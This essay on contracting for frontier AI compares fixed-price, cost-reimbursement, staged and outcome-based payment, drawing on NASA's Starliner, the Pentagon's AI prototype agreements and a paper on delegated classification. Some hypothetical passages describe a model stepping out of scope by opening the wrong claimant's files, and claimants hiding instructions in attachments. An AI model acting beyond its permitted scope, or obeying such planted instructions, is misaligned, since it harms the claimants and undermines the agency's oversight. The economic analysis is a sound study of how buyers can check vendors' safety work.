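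The claims vendor might spend $0.5 million building a script that imitates attackers, then use it to replace human testers who would have cost $1.5 million. The script misses some attacks, which makes the finished model worth $1.2 million less to the agency. The vendor gains $1 million, but the two sides together lose $0.2 million, because the $1.5 million saving doesn't cover the $0.5 million for the script and the $1.2 million of harm. In general, if finding a saving costs *e*, the saving is *c* and the harm to quality is *b*, the vendor goes ahead when *c* > *e*, but the work leaves the two sides better off together only when *c* − *b* > *e*.

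Hart and colleagues compare a contractor with a government employee, not two ways of paying a contractor. The employee has weaker incentives both to improve quality and to cut costs. But the argument about costs depends on who keeps the savings, so it also applies to how a contractor is paid. If the agency repaid the vendor's costs, the agency would keep the $1.5 million, and the vendor would have no financial reason to build the script.

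The result depends on several assumptions in the economic model, including that both sides can see a quality-reducing change, even though they cannot prove it to a court, and that the harm never exceeds the saving. Neither is safe to assume in the claims contract. A weak test that lets through one large leak of medical records could cost far more than the testers' wages. The agency would then gladly pay the vendor to keep the testers, but it may not know that they have gone. However, a vendor that hopes to sell to fifty more agencies may keep the testers to protect its reputation. The agency can also write the testers into the contract, as in the process clause that assigns four engineers for six weeks, but the vendor would then look for savings in something the clause doesn't mention.

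### The cost of changing a fixed price

In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) draw on private construction to compare fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. In their account, the buyer decides how complete a design to pay for, and a less complete design is more likely to need changes later. A fixed price gives the builder a strong reason to control costs, but the parties must negotiate each change. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the builder has little reason to economise, but the buyer can order a change and pay what it costs. They conclude that cost reimbursement suits complex projects better, because a complete design for them is too expensive.

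Renegotiation wastes money partly because the vendor knows what a change will cost and the buyer doesn't. Suppose handling video would be worth $1.2 million to the agency, which thinks the vendor's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1.5 million. If the agency can make only one offer, its best offer is $0.6 million. The vendor will accept if its cost is lower than that, which happens 40% of the time. But the change is worth making whenever the cost is below $1.2 million, which happens 80% of the time. So even when both sides act reasonably, half of the worthwhile changes never happen.

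As a rough comparison, suppose a fixed price saves $4 million through tighter cost control, and each change wastes $0.5 million in delay, legal fees and lost improvements. The fixed price then breaks even at eight changes. The routing work might need two, for a net saving of $3 million, while the scope work might need 20, for a net loss of $6 million.

Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, used highway paving bids to estimate adaptation costs, broadly defined. These averaged about 10% of the winning bid, far more than the distortions from bidders' private information or local market power. The figure is probably higher for frontier AI, because contractors have less experience with it than with paving roads, but there is no comparable measurement for AI contracts.

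Bajari and Tadelis assume that a buyer can get a more complete design by paying for it, which fits AI imperfectly. An architect can draw every door in a hospital if the client pays for the hours, but more drafting would not complete the scope clause in the same way. The case for a fixed price on that work is therefore weaker still. But cost reimbursement requires the buyer to check the vendor's costs, which is harder when engineers and computers serve many customers at once.

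### NASA's Commercial Crew Program

NASA has used fixed-price contracts for a purchase with demanding safety requirements. After retiring the Space Shuttle in 2011, it relied on Russian spacecraft to take its astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of a June 2026 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General. The companies would own their vehicles, and NASA would buy flights.

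Before regular missions, each vehicle had to make test flights and obtain human-rating certification, NASA's approval for carrying crew. NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* recounts that SpaceX and Boeing both agreed to provide certified vehicles by 2017. SpaceX obtained certification in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, while Boeing has still not obtained it.

Boeing's capsule, Starliner, flew without a crew in 2019 and failed to reach the station. NASA designated the problems a "high visibility close call" and planned to interview Boeing employees about the company's safety culture. A second uncrewed flight reached the station and returned in 2022 (Mynavi News, *ボーイングの宇宙船「スターライナー」、2028年の有人飛行再開をめざす NASAが示した改修計画とは*, 2026). In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts to the station, but several thrusters failed during the approach. Engineers regained control,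 but NASA later sent the capsule home empty. The astronauts, who had expected to be away for about ten days, returned in SpaceX's capsule the following March. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the contract, a loss that New Space Economy, a trade outlet, attributes to the fixed price.

In February 2026 NASA published its investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators found that NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had limited its insight into Starliner's development, according to SpaceQ. They also found that Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering and had not supervised its subcontractors closely enough. This left gaps in hardware qualification, the testing that shows whether a part can withstand flight. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes a passage saying that the rules had barred NASA teams from giving feedback during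 key design phases, or from requiring Boeing to resolve the feedback they submitted.

A reader's comment beneath Zimmerman's post quotes another finding, that the propulsion system lacked the required two-fault tolerance (the ability to keep working after two failures) for the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch. NASA had written a definite safety requirement, which the claims agency finds so hard to do, but for years it didn't know that the vendor had failed to meet that requirement.

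The Inspector General's audit adds that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of components that had already flown. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules. It also did not use its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data, so it never fully analysed the failures in simulation.

### How much the fixed price explains

Boeing's record looks like a case of the cost-cutting that Hart and colleagues describe. The company was losing money, every further test added to its losses, and the gaps appeared in testing that NASA could not easily see. But none of these findings establishes that Boeing skipped a test to save money, because poor engineering management would leave similar gaps however the contract was priced.

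SpaceX also worked for NASA on the same kind of contract, for less money. Zimmerman concludes that the problem was Boeing, not the freedom NASA gave its vendors. He overstates his case in saying that SpaceX delivered on time, since it obtained certification three years late. Still, its success makes it hard to argue that a fixed-price contract cannot produce a safe vehicle. A fixed price may do little harm to a strong vendor and a good deal to a weak one. SpaceX had also flown a cargo capsule to the station since 2012, so its task was more like adapting a proven design. Two vendors are too few to separate these explanations.

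The evidence against hands-off oversight is stronger than the evidence against fixed prices. NASA could have paid a fixed sum and still insisted on seeing test data. In practice, fixed prices and hands-off oversight tend to go together, because if the buyer asks for another test or document after signing, the vendor can treat the request as a change and charge for it. *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on NASA's later contracts for lunar landers, similarly argues that NASA's oversight tracks milestones well but gives it limited leverage in technical disputes over whether a vehicle is fit to carry people. Close supervision doesn't guarantee safety either. NASA supervised the Space Shuttle much more closely and lost two shuttles with their crews.

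Those lander contracts support the claim that fixed prices limit what the buyer pays. SpaceX's had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1% at the time of a March 2026 audit, according to New Space Economy. By contrast, a cost-reimbursement contract for a mobile rocket launcher grew from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion before NASA stopped the work, as NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes* reports. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of fixed prices, because growth in the contract's value excludes the vendor's own losses, such as Boeing's $2 billion.

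Boeing did not bear every cost of its delays either. In 2019 the Inspector General questioned $187 million in extra payments that NASA had intended to speed Boeing up (the office's 2026 audit summary puts the 2019 figure at $43 million). The 2026 audit questioned another $127.9 million, for flights that Boeing may never make. WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026) reports that NASA decided in September 2026 to spend about $359 million more to repair Starliner and certify a new rocket for it, replacing one that is going out of service. SpaceX plans to phase out its own capsule, so NASA depends on Boeing much as the power plant beside the coal mine depends on the mine.

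The auditors recommended that NASA delay payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified, and NASA agreed (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). The wording quoted in Behind the Black's *NASA's IG* refers to milestones for Starliner-3. NASA was thus paying towards the third mission in a series before the first had flown. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) lists that first mission, an uncrewed flight, for January 2027. The claims agency should similarly avoid paying to extend its model to a second office until the model has passed its safety checks in the first.

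### Repairs to the agency's contract

The agency could keep a fixed price for most of the work and pay for the uncertain parts separately. It might divide its $40 million into $2 million for defining the work, $28 million for a fixed-price build, $6 million for safety work, and $4 million held back for changes.

Under the safety line, the agency would reimburse the vendor for the time and computing it spends attacking the model and fixing the flaws it finds. The agency would keep any unspent money. A vendor that replaced $1.5 million of human testing with a script would lose $1.5 million in payments, so it would gain nothing from the switch. The vendor might instead charge ordinary debugging to the safety line or staff the safety work with beginners, so the agency would need time records and a say in who does the work. The line also covers only work that the parties can separate from the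 rest of the project. The choice of training data, for example, affects safety but would still fall under the fixed price.

The definition phase would come before the parties agree on the price of the build. For three months, the vendor and the agency's staff would go through old claims, list the records and tools each task needs, and attack the existing model to see which failures known methods can correct. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) gives a reason to work this way. It examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 and found that auctions may perform poorly when projects are complex and designs incomplete. Auctions may also discourage buyers from talking with contractors and learning from their expertise.

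If the phase reduced the expected number of changes to the scope work from 20 to 12, it would save $4 million and cost $2 million. On the earlier figures, cost reimbursement would still be $2 million cheaper, so the agency should be prepared to find that a fixed price doesn't make sense for that part. The vendor that writes the definition will also know more than its rivals and may tailor it to its own strengths. The agency could pay two vendors $1 million each and keep the right to use both sets of findings.

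The reserve would pay for changes at hourly and computing rates agreed when the contract is signed. The parties could still disagree about how many hours a change needs, but an expert could settle that within a week while the vendor kept working. They would also need a rule for newly discovered attacks, because the vendor will call fixing them a change and the agency will call them defects. One workable rule is for the vendor to pay for fixing vulnerabilities to any type of attack listed in an annex, and for the reserve to cover the rest.

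Vendors will take the reserve into account when they bid. Bidders in the paving study responded strategically to gaps in contracts, and an AI vendor could quote a low price for the build and recover the money through high rates for changes. The agency should therefore include the expected cost of changes when it compares bids. If it expects changes to take 4,000 hours, a bid of $27 million at $600 an hour comes to $29.4 million, while a bid of $28 million at $250 an hour comes to $29 million.

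## Paying for effort and buying in stages

The claims agency pays for the vendor's work under its $6 million safety line whether or not the work succeeds. It therefore has to make sure that the vendor makes a real effort, and that the agency can stop paying if that effort isn't producing results.

### Costs, hours and milestones

In a cost-reimbursement contract, the vendor's incentives depend mainly on the fee. Suppose the agency expects the safety work to cost $5.5 million and adds a fixed fee of $0.5 million. The vendor earns the same fee whether the work costs $4 million or $8 million, so it gains nothing by skipping tests but has little reason to hurry. If the fee were 8% of the cost, the vendor would earn another eight cents for every dollar it wasted. US federal law forbids this kind of fee.

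Some contracts give the vendor a share of any saving, say 20%, to make it more careful with money. This brings back part of the temptation of a fixed price. In the earlier example, the script that replaced human testers cut the vendor's costs by $1 million but made the model worth $1.2 million less. With a 20% share, the vendor would gain $0.2 million, while the agency would save $0.8 million and lose $1.2 million in quality. For safety work, a fixed fee is probably the better choice.

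The parties also have to agree on what computing costs. Suppose the safety work uses 500,000 chip-hours. The vendor spends $1.50 an hour to own and run each chip, but could rent it to another customer for $4 an hour. The bill is $0.75 million at the vendor's cost and $2 million at the rental price. Both figures are defensible, so the parties should settle the rate before signing.

A labour-hour contract pays a fixed rate for each hour worked, which covers wages, overheads and profit. The agency has to count hours but doesn't have to audit costs. But at a rate of $250, the vendor makes $30 an hour on an engineer who costs it $220 and $130 on a beginner who costs $120. This gives it a reason to send beginners and let them work slowly. The agency can set a separate rate for each grade, cap the hours and ask to approve the people, but it still can't tell from a timesheet how hard somebody tried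 to break the model.

Milestone payments are due when the vendor completes an agreed step. If the agency pays $400,000 for a log of 2,000 attempted attacks, it is paying for effort it can prove, and the payment has the same weakness as the process clause. If it pays the same sum only once the model resists 95% of a fresh set of attacks, the vendor bears the risk that the research won't work, much as under a fixed price. Paying too much early can also give the vendor a reason to stop. If the agency has already paid $5.5 million of the $6 million and the last step would cost the vendor $1 million, the vendor loses $0.5 million by finishing.

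### Deciding whether to continue

Buying in stages limits how much the buyer can lose on this kind of work. The buyer commits to a small first piece, reviews the results on an agreed date, and only then decides whether to buy the rest.

As before, the agency faces a 60% chance that known methods will keep the model in scope, at a cost of $20 million, and a 40% chance that the work will need new research costing $60 million. Suppose the agency reimburses these costs and values a model that stays in scope at $45 million. If it commits to all the work at once, the expected cost is $36 million and the expected gain is $9 million.

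Now suppose the agency first spends $2 million on the definition phase. If the phase reveals which case applies, the agency continues in the cheap case, for a gain of $25 million, and stops in the expensive one. The expected gain is 0.6 × 25 − 2, or $13 million. Staging raises the expected gain by $4 million because the agency no longer risks paying $60 million for something worth $45 million.

The benefit depends on how reliable the findings are. If the phase gives the right answer 90% of the time in either case, the expected gain falls to $10.9 million. At 80% it falls to $8.8 million, slightly less than the agency would get by committing at once. The vendor that carries out the phase also wants the second stage. If the vendor reports good news whatever it finds, the agency always continues, wastes $2 million, and expects to gain only $7 million. The agency therefore needs its own or third-party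 testers to check the findings.

When the date arrives, the agency should compare $45 million with the cost of what remains and ignore the $2 million, which it can't get back. Officials may find that hard, especially if the date falls when they have money to use up. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) cites a study of US federal procurement from 2004 to 2009, which found that agencies did 8.7% of their annual contract spending in the last week of the fiscal year, almost five times the weekly average. Information-technology projects contracted in that week also received substantially lower quality ratings. It would therefore be safer to set the date in October, when the new fiscal year has started, than in September.

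The agency could also start with two vendors and drop one, much as South Korea's national model competition starts with several teams and drops some. If each vendor's phase costs $2 million, and each has an independent 60% chance of finding that known methods are enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84% and the expected gain rises from $13 million to $17 million. But frontier developers use similar training methods, so they may well hit the same obstacle. If they always succeed or fail together, the second vendor doesn't raise the chance of success, and the expected gain falls to $11 million. The second vendor pays for itself only if it raises the chance of at least one success to 68% or more. It may also lower the price of the second stage while the agency can still choose between the two.

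### The Pentagon's prototype agreements

The fullest public example of staging in frontier AI is the set of agreements the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. Each is an "other transaction agreement", a US arrangement that is often used for prototypes and is exempt from most federal procurement rules. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards. Such exemptions attract companies that have never kept their books the way the government wants. They also make it harder for officials to check a company's costs, which is a reason to avoid cost reimbursement.

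The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but a ceiling like this does not commit the buyer to spending anything. The Army describes the $10 billion ceiling on its agreement with the software company Palantir as a maximum potential value. When the weapons maker Anduril signed an agreement with a $20 billion ceiling, its president, Matthew Steckman, said, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle," according to Observer.

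The Pentagon's announcement describes OpenAI's agreement as a "fixed amount" one, meaning that the Pentagon pays agreed sums rather than reimbursing costs. According to the announcement, the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 at the time of award, which is 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's records show the same type of agreement and the same initial obligation for Anthropic, Google and a fourth recipient. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) names the fourth recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be the entity through which xAI signed.

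At first, OpenAI's award looked more generous than that. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* noted its planned completion in July 2026 and contrasted it with big Pentagon technology contracts that guarantee only a small part of their headline value. But by 31 March 2026, according to HigherGov, the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the recorded value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. OpenAI's one-year agreement to train US Cyber Command staff in using AI was worth more, at $3.5 million, all of it obligated.

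OpenAI may have received more for its prototypes than the $2 million in these records. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site, and that anonymous access to the older database that did list them has been shrinking. Officials may also have recorded later work elsewhere. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) said that the four companies would compete for task orders, which are separate orders for a piece of work at a price. On the public evidence, though, the first stage was very small.

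The tasks combine engineering and advice. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, wanted agents for a variety of military work, and Anthropic said it would build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of released and heavily redacted files, reports that all four companies also agreed to give briefings on how their models perform, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military operations. They also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict dangers their own next models may bring. Later versions of the agreements added deliverables that the government has blacked out.

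The payment terms are less certain. An article on the technology site Unite.AI reports monthly payment milestones, success judged by end users, and follow-on production without a new competition. The article is machine-written, and The Intercept's accounts of the files don't describe a payment schedule, so the first two terms are plausible but unconfirmed. The third has a firmer basis, because US law lets the Pentagon move from a prototype to production without another competition if it chose the vendor competitively and the vendor completed the prototype successfully. HigherGov lists the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as competitively awarded.

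### What monthly payments buy in safety

If the terms were reported accurately, they protect the Pentagon's money fairly well. When a vendor stops cooperating, officials can withhold that month's payment without disputing the whole agreement. The buyer's staff also meet the vendor's engineers at each monthly milestone, often enough to hear bad news early if the engineers want to share it.

They do much less to make the model safe. Most of the published tasks are activities, such as briefings. An arbitrator could establish that a briefing took place, but not that it included the worst test result. The risk forecasts have the same weakness. It makes sense to ask the vendor for them because it knows more than anyone else about its next model. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that such companies' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and focused on risks that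 suit the companies. She also said that letting companies report on their own products is a conflict of interest.

End users can tell whether a tool helps them, but they are poor judges of rare failures. Suppose 500 staff share the claims agency's 200,000 monthly tasks, and the model steps out of scope twice in a month. At most two staff will encounter a failure, and they may not notice it. But many will notice if the model often refuses requests or hands claims back. If staff opinion decides whether a prototype has succeeded, the vendor has a strong reason to make the model more compliant and only a weak one to keep it in scope.

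Follow-on production makes that incentive much stronger. A vendor that has been promised $2 million and can hope for up to $198 million more will work hard to please whoever judges the prototype. The claims agency could use this incentive by defining success in two parts. Its staff would judge whether the model is useful, and testers who don't use it would judge whether it stays in scope. The agency would buy more only if both groups approved.

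The Pentagon dropped one of its four vendors, Anthropic, over limits on the use of its models, not over a failed prototype. It designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and a judge overturned the designation in August. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a "fast-tracked migration" to other models that was still under way in September. Replacing one vendor took about half a year even with three other frontier developers under agreement, so a smaller buyer with only one vendor would probably need longer.

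Little is known about whether staging has made any AI purchase safer. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has recommended that the Defense Department and three other agencies require their officials to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases. All four agreed, which suggests that they had not been doing so.

### Future business as an incentive

A vendor that wants the next contract may keep a promise that no court could enforce. Suppose the claims vendor promises to keep its best safety engineers on the agency's model after delivery. It could save $3 million by quietly moving them to another customer. If it keeps the promise, it can expect a profit of $1 million a year from the agency's later business, but it will lose that business if the agency finds out it broke the promise.

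Let *d* be the weight that the vendor puts on a dollar of profit next year compared with a dollar today. The future profits are then worth *d* + *d*<sup>2</sup> + *d*<sup>3</sup> + … = *d*/(1 − *d*) million dollars today. The vendor keeps its promise if the gain from breaking it is no more than *d*/(1 − *d*) times the yearly profit. Here the gain is $3 million, so *d* must be at least 0.75. At *d* = 0.8, for example, the future business is worth $4 million and the vendor keeps its promise, but at *d* = 0.7 it is worth only about $2.3 million and the vendor breaks it.

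The weight *d* is below 1 partly because later money is worth less and partly because the agency may not renew. If the vendor values next year's money at 92% of today's and has a 90% chance of renewal each year, *d* is about 0.83 and the promise holds. With an 80% chance, *d* is about 0.74 and the promise fails. So the right to stop, which protects the agency's money, can weaken the vendor's reason to behave well. The problem is smaller if the agency says in advance what would make it stop, because a vendor has more reason to behave well when it fears losing the work through a breach than through a change of minister.

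The calculation also assumes that the agency will discover a broken promise. If it has a 50% chance of noticing that the engineers have gone, then at *d* = 0.8 the vendor's expected loss is $2 million and its gain is $3 million, so it breaks the promise. The prospect of future business therefore works best as an incentive where the buyer can see the vendor's conduct but could not prove it in court, as with slow answers or evasive reports, and works badly for hidden safety work. It also weakens as the relationship nears a known end, because in the last year the vendor has no future business to lose.

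Frontier developers seem to care about later government sales. In 2025 the General Services Administration announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, and that xAI would offer Grok to agencies for $0.42 each. Neither price covers the company's costs, so both companies presumably expect to earn the money back later. They may do this by serving agencies well, or by raising prices once agencies have rebuilt their work around the product. If they rely on raising prices, the prospect of future business does little to improve safety.

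### Bargaining power

The yearly profit in the formula is what the vendor earns from this buyer beyond what the same engineers and chips could earn it elsewhere. This profit may be very small when other customers are waiting for computing capacity. Even a large government contract is small compared with the vendors' revenue. In June 2025, Breaking Defense put the $200 million ceiling at 2% of OpenAI's claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion. The ceiling is 1% a year if spread over two years, and the sum obligated at award is 0.02%.

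The share has shrunk since. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026, while the company was in open dispute with the Pentagon. That increase was 50 times the ceiling of the agreement Anthropic stood to lose. By the autumn of 2026, both companies were reporting revenue several times higher than these figures, so the ceiling would now be a small fraction of 1% of either company's yearly revenue, and the claims agency's $40 million would be an even smaller share.

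Revenue probably understates a government's influence over a vendor, because other customers watch what the government does. OpenAI used its Pentagon award to launch OpenAI for Government, an initiative to win more public work. If ten other agencies, each worth $1 million a year in profit, would also leave a vendor that broke its promise to the claims agency, the yearly profit at stake rises from $1 million to $11 million. The vendor would then keep its promise at any *d* above about 0.21. Agencies would therefore gain influence by telling each other how their vendors behave.

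The claims agency could instead hire a smaller firm that builds on a developer's model. A $40 million contract would matter a great deal to a firm with yearly revenue of $60 million, so the agency would have more power over it. But the firm could not retrain the underlying model, so it would have less control over safety.

### Writing the relationship down

David Frydlinger, a Swedish lawyer, and Oliver Hart propose a formal relational contract in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019). The signed text sets out shared goals and principles, such as honesty, loyalty and fairness in sharing costs and gains, and sets up a joint body that meets regularly to apply them. They start from the idea that trouble often begins when something unexpected happens and each side feels entitled to a different outcome. The side that feels cheated then does the minimum. Agreeing on principles beforehand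 should narrow the range of outcomes that either side can think fair. One of their examples is a Canadian health authority and a group of hospital doctors, who turned to such a contract after a long dispute.

For the claims agency, this might mean a board that meets monthly, with three people from each side. The vendor would have to tell the board within five days about any new weakness in the model, including any it found while working for other customers. If claimants began hiding instructions in attachments, the board would start from an agreed principle, perhaps that each side pays for the problems it is better placed to prevent. The vendor might then retrain the model while the agency paid to screen the attachments, and they would avoid the argument over changes and defects.

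Principles are no easier to prove than safety. An arbitrator who can't say what "scope" means will not do much better with "loyalty". Frydlinger and Hart would answer that the principles are mainly meant to help the parties settle matters themselves. That is fair, but the principles don't change the vendor's financial incentives. A vendor that gains $3 million by moving its engineers, and stands to lose $2.3 million of later business, still comes out ahead by moving them, even if it attends every meeting. The board helps mainly by making a broken promise easier to notice.

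Public buyers have less to offer in return for a vendor's loyalty than private companies do, because they must treat bidders fairly and usually cannot promise anyone the next contract. A vendor that works closely with the buyer may also influence what the buyer wants. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon's agreements already have the vendors "inform" its strategy on frontier AI. Officials who take a company's advice on what to buy next may find it awkward to reject that company's prototype.

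A joint body also needs the power to make decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the department plans to convene a working group of frontier developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff, and calls it a forum for dialogue. A forum can share information but cannot order a vendor to retrain a model. The claims agency should therefore write down what happens when its board splits three to three. In urgent cases, such as when a model has begun opening the wrong files, the agency should be able to suspend the model first and go to the board afterwards.

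## Paying for outcomes

The claims agency could stop paying the vendor by the hour and pay according to what the model does. The vendor would then bear the risk that its research fails, and could use whatever methods it thought best. But the agency would need a measurable result that comes close to what it wants.

### Forms of payment

One form is a bonus for reaching a threshold on a test. The agency might add $2 million to the price if the model sends at least 97% of test claims to the right department, two percentage points above the required level. The vendor knows what to aim for. But a vendor whose model scores 96.9% earns no more than one whose model scores 95%, and a small change in the scoring rules can move a model across the threshold.

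Under a price per successful task, the agency might pay $1 for each claim that the model completes without help, for a total of up to $200,000 a month. The vendor earns money only while the model works, so it has a reason to maintain the model once it is in use. The vendor also loses $1 whenever the model passes a doubtful claim to a human.

A buyer can also offer a prize to any developer that meets a published test, with developers paying for their own attempts. In the earlier example, known methods cost $20 million and have a 60% chance of keeping the model in scope. A vendor that would give up if those methods failed needs a prize of at least $33 million to break even. If two such vendors compete, their chances are independent, and they split the prize if both succeed, each can expect 42% of the prize. The prize then has to be about $48 million for each to break even. The agency values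 the model at only $45 million, so it can offer enough to attract one vendor but not two.

In an advance purchase commitment, the buyer promises to buy the product at a set price if somebody makes one that passes the test. At $1 per claim, one agency would pay $12 million over five years, too little to cover $20 million of development. Ten agencies making the same promise together would offer $120 million. But the developer has to trust the agencies, because once it has spent its money, they could interpret the test more strictly or demand a lower price. This is the hold-up problem again, except that the developer is now the party at risk.

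Finally, the agency can deduct money for failures, say $50,000 for each proven breach of scope. Two proven breaches a month would cost the vendor $1.2 million a year. Contracts usually cap such deductions, which makes them a weak deterrent against the worst failures.

### What sellers of AI agents count as success

According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, the customer-service software company charges $0.99 per outcome for its AI agent, Fin, on top of a monthly base plan. The main kind of outcome is a resolution, which means the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or doesn't ask for anything more. Silence for 24 hours counts as a resolution. Intercom also charges if a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge.

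For phone calls, Intercom counts a resolution once a caller has received at least one answer and the call then ends "for any reason", which, read literally, includes a dropped line. For sales work, it charges $9.99 for each prospect that Fin classifies as meeting the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for each one that it doesn't. Intercom therefore earns about ten times as much when Fin accepts a prospect as when it rejects one. The buyer writes the criteria, and nothing suggests that Intercom has tuned Fin to apply them generously, but a buyer should still check a sample of these decisions.

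In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's staff defend the pricing by saying that customers can review what Fin resolved and judge its value themselves. They also say that Intercom now carries much of the risk, because it earns less if Fin does badly. Intercom can comfortably carry this risk because the outcomes are cheap and frequent. If Fin resolves 60% of conversations on average, chance alone will typically change the bill for 10,000 conversations by less than 1%.

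The claims agency could borrow one of these terms. Intercom charges the same $0.99 when Fin hands a conversation to a person because the buyer's procedure requires it. If the agency likewise paid $1 when the model sent staff a claim that the agency's rules reserve for them, the vendor would lose nothing by the referral.

A lack of complaints would be a poor measure of whether the model stays in scope. If the model opened the file of a claimant's brother, the claimant wouldn't know to complain, and the agency would count the claim as a success and pay $1 for it.

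### Paying by test accuracy

*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows how a buyer should pay for machine-learning work when it can see only a test result. The buyer wants a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, as the agency's model sorts claims into departments. It first announces how much it will pay for each possible test score, up to a fixed budget. The vendor then chooses how many labelled examples to buy and trains the classifier on them. The buyer can't see how many the vendor used, so it tests the classifier on fresh examples and pays according to the score.

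The vendor can save money by labelling fewer examples, and if the score is disappointing it can blame bad luck. A flat payment gives it no reason to label more than the minimum. Payment in proportion to accuracy is not much better. Suppose careful labelling would cost the claims vendor $1 million more than careless labelling and raise the model's true accuracy from 96.5% to 97.5%. If the agency pays $1.2 million multiplied by the accuracy, careful labelling raises the payment by only $12,000.

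The best payment rule pays the buyer's whole budget *B* if the test score is one that the careful model is more likely to get than the careless one, and nothing otherwise. Let *p*(*j*) be the chance that the careful model gets *j* answers right, and *q*(*j*) the chance that the careless one does. Each dollar promised for score *j* changes the vendor's expected reward for being careful by *p*(*j*) − *q*(*j*), so it helps only when *p*(*j*) is larger than *q*(*j*). Under the best rule, that reward is *B* × *D*, where *D* is the sum of *p*(*j*) − *q*(*j*) over the scores that earn the payment. If care costs an extra *c*, the vendor takes care when *B* × *D* is at least *c*, so the smallest payment that works is *c*/*D*.

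A higher score usually means the vendor is more likely to have been careful. Where that holds, the contract needs only a single pass mark, above which the vendor earns the payment. Saig and colleagues prove that designing the contract is the same problem as designing the most powerful statistical test for deciding which of two hypotheses produced the data.

In a test of 2,000 claims, the best pass mark for the agency is 1,941 right answers. The careful model passes about 91% of the time and the careless one about 10%. The difference, *D*, is about 0.81, so a bonus of roughly $1.2 million is enough. Paying by test result is therefore cheap for routing claims.

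The same formula gives a very different result for the scope clause. In the earlier example, the careful vendor's model breaches scope twice a month and the careless vendor's four times a month. In a test of 2,000 tasks, the careful vendor's model has a 98% chance of committing no breach, and the careless vendor's has a 96% chance. *D* is about 0.019, so if care again costs an extra $1 million, the bonus has to be about $52 million, more than the price of the whole contract. The agency would also pay it almost every time, whether or not the vendor took care.

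Observing the model for longer greatly reduces the bonus. If the agency counts breaches over a month of normal use, the bonus falls to about $2.3 million, and over a year it falls to just over $1 million. These figures assume that the agency notices every breach. If it notices one in ten, the bonus with a year of observation rises to about $2.1 million. That is still affordable, so it makes sense to hold back some of the money until the model has been in use for a while.

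The result assumes that the buyer knows the vendor's costs and the learning curve, meaning how accuracy tends to rise with the number of examples. With more than two levels of effort, the proof also requires diminishing returns to extra spending. The vendor is assumed to care only about expected profit. A small firm that fears losing money would ask for higher payments. In concurrent work cited in the paper, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues made different assumptions and found that payments rising linearly with accuracy are roughly optimal.

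Saig and colleagues calculated how often a contract with a pass mark is best, using a database that records how accurate various learning methods became as they received more data. These contracts were optimal in more than 85% of cases. The calculations assumed a vendor that always chose whatever made it the most money, and did not involve real vendors.

They also studied a buyer that has to estimate the learning curve from a small pilot set. If the buyer underestimated what the vendor could achieve, it lost a little accuracy. If it overestimated by even a small amount, accuracy collapsed, because the vendor's best choice was to use the smallest possible dataset. In the claims contract, if the agency set the mark at 98%, half a point above what careful work achieves, the careful model would pass less than 10% of the time. A bonus of $1.2 million would then be worth about $0.1 million to the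 vendor, which would skip the careful work and save $1 million. Nobody has a reliable learning curve for staying in scope, so a mark that seems suitably strict could easily lead the vendor not to try.

### Measured and unmeasured effort

*Delegated Classification* models a vendor with only one task, whereas the claims vendor has to make its model both capable and safe. The agency can measure capability much better than safety. Holmström and Milgrom showed that strong rewards for measurable work draw effort away from other work, so strongly rewarding capability here would draw effort away from safety.

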